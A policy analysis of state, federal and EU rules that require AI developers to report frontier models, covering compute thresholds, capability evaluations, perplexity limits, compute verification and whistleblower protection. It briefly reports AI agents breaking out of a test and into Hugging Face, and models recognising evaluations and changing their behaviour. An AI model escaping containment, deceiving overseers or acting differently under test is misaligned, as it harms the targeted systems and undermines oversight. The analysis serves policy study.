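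Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take them off the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's findings, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but lawmakers dropped the requirement.

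The Illinois audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, not the disclosure statement, which is in a different section. The audit could catch a registered developer that leaves a second model out of its risk assessments. But a company that has wrongly decided it is below 10^26, or not "large", won't hire an auditor, so the audit can't find a developer that has never registered.

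### Enforcement and the attempt to change SB 53

No state appears to have penalised a developer for a missing or false filing. This is unsurprising in New York and Illinois, where the first disclosure statements aren't due until 1 January 2027.

California's act has had one prominent test, which concerned incident reporting. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state concluded that the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

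California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit concerns how OpenAI ran its models, so a victory for the state wouldn't establish much about late or missing reports.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI published its request, apparently without an amendment. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights a framework for independent AI auditors among the session's AI laws, but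 no change to SB 53. Even if adopted, OpenAI's proposal would not have required developers to notify the state of a new model, so the state could not have asked about monitoring for models it didn't know existed.

### Are these duties too light?

Supporters of light disclosure can argue that it adds little work for developers. A developer can meet the transparency duty with the "system card" that many companies already publish for each model. Latham & Watkins expects firms that comply with the California and New York acts to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. A firm also has little reason to hide a crossing that brings few new duties. Light rules also suit lawmakers who don't yet know which safety measures work. Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it close to California's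 text.

Critics argue that California gave up too much. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that after the July attack, Wiener said Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. The attack supports the critics on one point. It was the first well-known case of AI agents breaking out of a test, and California's reporting rules didn't cover it even though the company is based there. It doesn't show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack.

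The critics seem right about the content of threshold reports, and the supporters seem right about the burden. The acts require a large developer to give the addresses of its offices, but not an estimate of the compute used for each model. The developer could send the state that estimate, with the calculation behind it, with almost no extra work. Officials could then check it against cloud bills and outside estimates, and the developer would have no new safety duty.

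### The dispute over federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Trump has issued an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". In a later framework, the White House called for preempting state laws on AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York acts possible prime targets. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court to strike the acts down or Congress to override them.

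The three state acts use the same compute and revenue limits to decide who is covered. They differ mostly in deadlines, renewals and audits, which add paperwork but rarely conflict. The usual argument for preemption is that companies shouldn't have to follow a different law in every state. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the three acts share a template and have effectively become a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits the rules on who is covered.

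The states reply that the federal government has not replaced their laws with anything. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a review of advanced models before release. The review is voluntary, so a developer that wants to keep a model secret can decline to take part.

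All three acts let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own requirements. California and New York can do this for incident reports. Illinois can do it for its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

### The federal bills of late 2026

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

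Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

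An approval rule would strengthen the incentive to report. Under the state acts, a developer that hides a crossing can still sell the model and risk a fine. Under the MONITOR Act, it couldn't lawfully release the model, and large customers would probably ask for proof of approval. Hiding a crossing could then cost the developer the whole value of the launch, which for a leading company is far more than $3 million. The rule would have less effect on models that a company keeps for its own research, because the company doesn't need to release them.

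Resident evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be more useful for unreleased models. They could watch training runs as they happened and check the developer's totals against its records. But the regulator has to know where to send them, so a new company above the threshold would still have to identify itself.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the New York and Illinois statements could continue alongside a federal filing. Congress could also preempt the state laws without creating its own filing requirement. The federal government would then depend on what developers choose to disclose, as it has since January 2025, and the states would lose their lists of developers.

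## Reports triggered by what a model can do

The US state acts and the withdrawn federal order all use a compute total to decide who has to report. Even the EU, whose legal test is capability, uses compute to decide when a developer must notify. A law could instead require a report when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. That would track the danger more closely, but it would give the developer more control over when the duty begins. The best evidence on how a capability trigger would work comes from the thresholds developers have set for themselves.

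### From a description to a decision

A capability threshold starts with a written description of an ability. The developer runs tests meant to show whether a model has it, and then someone has to judge whether the results mean the model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

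For CB-1, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did worse at designing DNA that would get past gene synthesis companies' screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1 and applied safeguards as if it had.

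The model also passed some of the marks set for CB-2. It did better than three-quarters of the human participants at designing RNA sequences, and it beat a program trained on protein data at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic has no formula for turning these scores into a decision. It still decided that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, because experts who worked with the model found that it rarely had new ideas, judged plans poorly and sometimes misstated what published papers had found.

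A dishonest report is much harder to prove when it concerns a model's capabilities than when it concerns compute. A false compute total contradicts the developer's logs, but there may be no record that contradicts a lenient judgement about mixed results. Even the experts Anthropic consulted disagreed, with two chemists rating the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and a third giving it zero.

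### What the developer controls

The developer chooses the tests, and small decisions about scoring can determine the result. On the RNA task, Anthropic ran the model eight times and compared its average with the human scores. One run beat the best human participant at predicting how sequences would perform, but the average had to do so for the model to meet the mark. If each attempt has an independent one in eight chance of beating the best human, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. The extra attempts help only if they can tell which one succeeded, so neither the average nor the best run is obviously the right score to use.

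Test results also depend on how hard the developer tries to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic used a version of the model without the usual safeguards for much of its biology testing, because the ordinary version refuses many of the questions. A developer that tested only the ordinary version would record a lower ability than a thief could get from the stolen model. Time limits, tools and the testers' skill also change the scores.

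Tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic no longer runs its automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of its model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and the targets were simulated people. That judgment may well be correct, but a developer trying to avoid a legal duty could give the same reasons.

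A model may also distort a test by acting differently when it recognises one. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's reviewers found signs of a model recognising a test and letting this affect a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These audits measure behaviour rather than skill, so they don't show that either model hid biological knowledge, but they make a low score somewhat less reassuring.

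A developer can most easily avoid a duty to report what a model can do by postponing the test, since it can sell the model without ever finding out whether the model helps people make weapons.

### The decisions on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. It had treated the earlier Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence in a review of the new model's system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

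Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers with little bearing on the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were.

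Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher score would have changed it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. That doubt seems well founded, because Anthropic's case rests on weaknesses in how the model works with people, and Anthropic reported in its September card that better prompting and tools partly fixed similar weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. Someone could therefore find a technique that takes a model over the threshold months after release, with no new training to trigger another round of tests.

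Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research led to a sharper disagreement. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic judges by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate can't settle the question because it falls just short of a doubling and its range extends well above one. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's own measures either, because the company removed many of them from its public report as sensitive.

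A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold definitions for both AI research and new weapons. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new weapons definition considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways the model might help. Anthropic may simply have wanted a clearer test. But if a legal duty depended on the definition, the authority would have to approve any changes. Otherwise, a developer could raise the threshold whenever a model came close to it.

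### What counts as knowing

A law could start the reporting period at different points, depending on how it defines knowledge. Under **actual knowledge**, the period starts when the developer knows that its model has crossed the threshold. Under **reasonable belief**, it starts when the developer has enough evidence for a sensible person to conclude that the model has crossed it. Under a **should have known** standard, it starts when a careful developer would have had that evidence, even if the actual developer didn't look for it.

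A hypothetical developer's safety policy requires a four-week trial with human novices whenever a model scores above 0.80 on an automated biology test, but the law allows two weeks for a report.

- 2 March: an unfinished version scores 0.84.
- 9 March: the trial is due to start, but managers postpone it until after the launch.
- 18 May: outside biologists, hired to help write safety documents, report that the model would greatly help a novice make a known weapon.
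- 15 June: the developer releases the model.
- 29 June: the trial starts.
- 27 July: the trial ends. Novices with the model completed 60% of the steps, and novices without it completed 20%.
- 10 August: the developer's risk committee decides that the model has crossed the threshold.

| Standard | Event that starts the two weeks | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The committee decides, 10 August | 24 August |
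| Reasonable belief | The biologists report, 18 May | 1 June |
| Should have known | The postponed trial would have ended, 6 April | 20 April |

The three deadlines span 18 weeks, and only the last falls after the release. An authority could argue that the firm actually knew on 27 July, when its staff saw the results. The firm would reply that no one empowered to decide had reached a conclusion. The firm could also have delayed the committee's meeting by another month.

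A reasonable-belief standard, which New York and Illinois use for incident reports, would prevent that tactic, but it depends only on the evidence the firm has. If the developer had never hired the biologists, its two-week period would probably have started on 27 July, because a single automated score on an unfinished model is weak evidence. If it had also cancelled the trial, the period might never have started.

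The should-have-known standard covers the missing trial, and it works well here because the company's own policy required one. Without such a policy, an authority would have to prove what a careful developer would have tested, and evaluators have no agreed method. A court that already knows the model was dangerous may also think the early signs were clearer than they were. The standard could be unfair to a small company with no biologists on its staff, and it would give every company a reason to keep its safety policy vague.

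It is probably better to combine a reasonable-belief standard with a separate duty to run certain tests by certain dates. The authority would then only have to show that the developer missed a test, much as it could penalise a firm for failing to keep compute records. The law could reserve its largest penalties for cases of actual knowledge.

### Perplexity as a substitute

A single number that developers can calculate during training would avoid many of these arguments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If a model gives the correct token a probability pᵢ at each of N steps, then

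loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a set loss until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, with the limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. On OpenAI's own unpublished code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when the company's models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

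In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and three objections to a limit on loss. First, loss leaves out the gains from later reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, while GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. Second, developers can alter the measured loss by changing how they arrange training or format the test. Third, a limit on loss would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

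The history of OpenAI's models supports the first objection. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. A perplexity trigger set just below GPT-4's level would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' private models.

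Comparisons between companies are harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 690, its loss per token is 0.69 when it is divided into 1,000 tokens and 0.53 when it is divided into 1,300. A developer could therefore use longer tokens to raise its loss per token and move away from a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this effect.

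Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a cruder trick in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler handicap unless they read the training code and tried to draw out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit judged by a reasonable third party, though Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one. They think an outsider could fairly easily create a shared test text for all the companies.

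Perplexity looks more useful as a trigger for reports than as a limit on development. A developer that crosses a reporting threshold can carry on training, so it has less to gain by manipulating the figure. Perplexity also reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which a compute total misses. An authority could run the test itself, using a secret text, but it would still need other tests for abilities that come from reinforcement learning.

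### Fixed dates and precautionary reports

If the law sets when a developer must test, the developer can't avoid the duty to report by not testing. The law could require tests every three months, whenever a model's training compute has doubled since the last full test, and before staff start using a new model widely. Combining calendar and compute triggers helps because better tools can make a model more capable without more training, and a fast-improving model could go untested for weeks between quarterly tests.

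The main objection is cost. Automated tests are cheap, but trials with people take weeks and need scarce experts. If a full round costs $1 million, testing a model four times a year costs $4 million. That is small next to a $70 million training run, but it would burden a developer with many models. Anthropic already omits some of the most demanding tests for models that aren't among its most capable. A law could also limit testing by requiring human trials only after a model's score on automated tests passes a warning level, provided the authority replaces tests that have become too easy.

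A developer could also have to report when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies already take precautions in such cases. In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 although it was unsure whether the model had reached the relevant threshold, as gentic.news notes in an article arguing that gaps in measurement bias decisions towards "not crossed". OpenAI took a similar approach to biology with its ChatGPT agent that July. Under this rule, a developer could not avoid reporting by calling a test inconclusive.

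The rule would produce false alarms. Suppose developers release 20 large models in a year. Two have the dangerous ability, and developers can't rule it out for those two and ten others. Officials would get ten unnecessary reports. If each costs $100,000 to review, the total is $1 million, which seems reasonable for finding both dangerous models. The greater risk is that nearly every new model eventually qualifies and officials stop reading the reports carefully. Intermediate warning levels, which gentic.news also suggests, would help officials decide which reports to examine first.

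A precautionary report should have lighter consequences than a confirmed crossing. If a developer has a 10% chance of being caught for not reporting, and reporting would trigger duties that cost $50 million, the penalty needed to deter silence is $450 million. If the first report brings only questions and extra tests costing $2 million, a penalty of $18 million is enough.

### Outside evaluators and unreleased models

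Outside evaluators reduce the developer's control over how hard testers try. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and published two reviews, one of the version it first received and one anticipating Anthropic's changes, so readers could see what changed after an outsider raised questions. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has announced a pilot with OpenAI that works towards placing evaluators inside the company.

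These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can decline them or limit what the evaluators see. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing California's SB 53, proposes letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that the state needs a stronger supply of evaluators. Few people can judge both advanced models and biological weapons, and many of them already work for or with the developers. Evaluators inside a company could also leak its methods, or a list of the dangerous tasks its model does well. An authority could choose the evaluators itself and publish only their conclusions, but outsiders would then have to trust the authority.

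Unreleased models need their own reports, because developers may use them for months before the public learns they exist. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both models heavily for coding and other work.

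The disclosure came in a report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, whether or not it has a new product. The same report revealed that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A duty to report only when a model crossed a new threshold might have led to neither disclosure. But the report appeared 30 days after the period it covered, so a regular schedule can't replace prompt notice of a serious finding.

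Developers object that they train many experimental versions and that reporting each one would help their competitors. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many versions it never intended to release. A law could limit the number of reports by covering only models that staff use widely or that approach a warning level. The argument about competitors is weaker for a confidential filing than for a public one. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show rivals where the company stood, but considered shared safety measures urgent enough to publish the figures anyway.

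## How a false or missing report would be found

Officials can check a declared compute total against logs and bills to see whether it is too low. If they receive no report, they first have to find out that the model exists and which company to ask for those records.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures from developers. None has an independent technical way to confirm a compute total or check whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run. For now, a false or missing report would most likely be found through documents, questions and tips.

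### Checking a declared figure

The EU has the strongest legal starting point. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including those below the systemic-risk threshold, to document each model's training compute, training time and energy use. The AI Office can ask for these documents.

Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre has a chapter on how an authority could check a developer's figures. The easiest check is to compare the developer's design-based and chip-based totals, and an authority could add an estimate from electricity use. If the 40,000 chips in the earlier example draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they use about 117 gigawatt-hours over 87 days. A developer that declared only 30,000 chips should have used about 88 gigawatt-hours, so its electricity bill would not match. But electricity use depends mainly on how many chips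 ran and for how long, so this estimate would do little to expose a false figure for how much of the chips' computing capacity was used.

Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A developer could understate its total by a third and stay well within that margin. The developer also supplies all the inputs, so this check is better at finding careless errors than fraud.

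Cloud companies keep their own records of which chips a customer rented, for how many hours and with what network connections, because they need them for billing and maintenance. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but they give only an upper bound on the computation that counts toward the limit. A bill for 40,000 chips over 87 days shows that the customer could have performed 3 × 10^26 operations at full speed, or 1.2 × 10^26 at 40% of full speed. Some of the chips may have been used to answer users' questions or run failed experiments that the law doesn't count. The records can therefore show that a firm rented too few chips to reach the limit, but a large bill is only a reason to investigate further. They are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as at Google.

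Training logs are more informative because they record how fast the chips ran and which saved weights each run started from. But the developer holds them, and cloud companies don't normally collect customers' code or data. The best available check is probably to demand the logs and compare their dates and chip numbers with the cloud company's bill. Benchmark scores are too imprecise to settle a close case, but Erben and colleagues suggest using them for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the limit.

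### Chips that record their own work

An authority would depend less on logs if the chips kept a count that nobody could alter. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

Engineers have proposed stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A sealed case is easier to protect, but a single successful attack defeats it. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip.

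Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and that it would take another four years to become common. If work began in January 2027, most chips would have one by sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even a perfect meter would only count operations, so there could still be disputes about which of them the law includes in a model's total.

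### Finding a run nobody declared

Outsiders know little about who has crossed the thresholds. In January 2026, weeks after California's act took effect, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI. Others may have trained models above 10^26 FLOP without disclosing how much compute they used.

Missing reports are easier to find because few companies have enough chips to cross the thresholds. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a map of large computing clusters and their owners. An authority could start with public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was buying 350,000 H100s, and add compulsory reports from cluster owners and chip sellers. It could then question any company that has many chips but has filed no report.

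A register with a threshold of about 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the level in the withdrawn US order, would cover every cluster able to reach 10^26 operations within about 290 days, assuming the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. It would also include many clusters that never train a frontier model.

Identity checks on cloud customers would help find false or missing reports from developers who rent chips. The US order called for such checks on foreign customers, much as banks identify account holders. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the reporting threshold, without looking at data or code. Because a customer can rent from several companies, someone would have to combine the counts.

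Electricity use makes large sites hard to hide. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, while the hypothetical cluster of 40,000 chips would use about 1.3 million. But meter readings can't show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published measure of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Erben and colleagues would use satellite images and similar surveillance only as a last resort, against firms that officials already suspect of persistent fraud.

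Software can narrow the search by classifying jobs from their power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one study, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. When training runs are rare, 95% accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it flags 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

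| Evidence | Checking a declared total | Finding an undeclared run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's documents and logs | Useful, but the developer supplies them | Little help | The EU can demand them now |
| Cloud billing records | Give an upper bound | Useful if cloud companies report large customers | Records exist; regular reporting is a proposal |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Little help | Show who rents many chips | Proposal, with a US precedent |
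| Register of clusters and chip sales | Rough check | Shows who could train a large model | Proposal; US cluster reporting ended in 2025 |
| Electricity use | Rough check | Reveals large sites but not their purpose | Meters exist; recognising AI training needs more work |
| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | Strong check | Useful once most chips have them | Needs research |

### Putting divided workloads back together

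If a developer splits a training run, cloud companies' records might not show any single job above the limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to identify the parts and add up their compute.

Seferis and Fist's method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. It also assumes that these companies can record how much computing each job uses and how quickly its machines exchange data, can verify who their customers are, and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Finally, it assumes that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, since a model that takes three years or more will be out of date. The companies' records largely exist already. Reporting between companies exists only in part, and Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, because the United States,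 the EU and China would have to coordinate.

The method first sorts jobs by total operations, speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest starting at 10^24 operations for a legal limit of 10^26, so that the method also picks up small parts of a larger run. The method then adds up each customer's suspect jobs and marks the customer for inspection if the combined total or speed is too high.

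Seferis and Fist didn't test this method on real or simulated cloud data, so they report no error rates. They argue that a developer can disguise training by adding other activity but can't remove the computing that training needs. This is a good reason to think the method would miss few large runs on the clouds it covers, but it doesn't show how many innocent customers the method would flag.

The number of inspections could be large. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold low enough that a developer staying below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, the threshold would be about 10^18 operations per second, or about 2,600 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. A company that used that many chips only to run a chatbot or forecast the weather would also face inspection. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections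 because few companies can afford frontier training, but an authority with a small staff might not keep up.

Developers that own their data centres are harder to check because no outside cloud company has a record of their jobs. Training spread over many sites is also harder to detect, and Seferis and Fist recommend that governments monitor advances in it.

### Privacy, cost and foreign providers

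Cloud companies' customers may object that reports would reveal their plans. A record of who rented 50,000 chips, and when, would be valuable to a competitor. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with identifiers, and a regulator needs totals rather than code or data. But identifiers give little protection when only a handful of companies could afford to rent that many chips. Strict limits on who may read the reports would probably protect customers better.

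Cost is a weaker objection to using billing records, since cloud companies already collect them. It is a stronger objection to inspections, to redesigned chips, and to making small cloud companies build a reporting system. A high reporting threshold would exempt most small companies.

The EU's hardest problem is that about 75% of data centres, and most large clusters and chip sellers, are outside Europe, so the Commission would have to enforce its rules abroad or rely on other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof. If most developers did this, it would raise questions about any that refused. But this approach can't reveal a company the Commission doesn't know about. The United States is better placed to require reports, because the largest cloud companies and Nvidia are American,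 but it dropped its reporting plan in January 2025.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees can help with both tasks because they may know the true total and whether the company reported it. The best-known evidence on their role comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It used about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought each one to light.

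Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets (7%). Journalists and industry-specific regulators exposed 13% each. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while an outsider has to look for it. An engineer who schedules training runs, or a cloud company's account manager, would probably come across evidence of a false or missing report in the same way.

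The study covers only frauds that somebody found, so it can't show the share of all frauds that employees expose. Nearly all the cases were settled without an admission of guilt. Journalists and investors also have reasons to investigate accounting fraud, because it has victims and its discovery can make a share price collapse. A missing threshold report harms nobody immediately, so an AI authority may depend on insiders even more than accounting fraud investigators do.

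In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed significantly. The study found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress introduced in 2002 had any effect, although it had only about two years of data from after their introduction.

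Auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after a 2002 standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*. Those auditors are more likely to find a false compute total if checking it is explicitly part of their job.

### Whistleblower rules for AI developers

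California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, as the act defines that term, even if no one has broken the law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

Critics say California's whistleblower protections leave out too many people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Tech Policy Press) similarly criticises the definition of a covered employee. The law also excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

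The Institute for Law & AI agrees that the new protection for reporting dangers is too narrow, but replies that California's general labour law already protects every employee who reports a breach of the law, including a breach of SB 53. This is largely convincing for missing reports. An engineer outside the safety team who tells the attorney general that the company never published a required transparency report is reporting a breach, and so is protected.

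The case for relying on whistleblowers is less convincing for false compute totals. The people who know the total are likely to work on computing infrastructure or finance, and many of them may not be "covered" employees under SB 53. Since the law may not prohibit a false total, an employee who reported one would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken some other duty to be protected, which is a difficult legal judgment for an engineer to make before risking a job.

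Another weakness is the small fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million. Employees can also sue, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Tech Policy Press argues that the act's lack of compensatory and punitive damages will lead to further litigation, but the Institute expects that employees who win could recover damages under existing law.

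Illinois used the same definition of a covered employee, but it also amended its general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who, in good faith, discloses or threatens to disclose a violation of the AI act. The general act also protects any employee who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. An engineer outside the safety team therefore has broader protection in Illinois than in California. However, the AI act's largest penalties don't apply to retaliation.

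New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of dangers to public health and safety, including a danger to a single person. Employees still lack the internal reporting channel that California and Illinois require, and the notices that tell staff in Illinois about their rights.

The EU set up its own whistleblower channel before its enforcement powers took effect. The channel opened at the end of November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, among others (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can file anonymously in any official EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report. This is useful for reports about compute, because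 an engineer could first say that a total is false and later explain which log proves it. Legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted when the tool opened.

Many people with relevant evidence work in California, where EU whistleblower protection may not cover them. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of federal, state or local law, but the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks comes from EU law. An engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office that the company had skipped its notice might therefore have no clear protection under either system, unless the same facts also showed a breach of American law.

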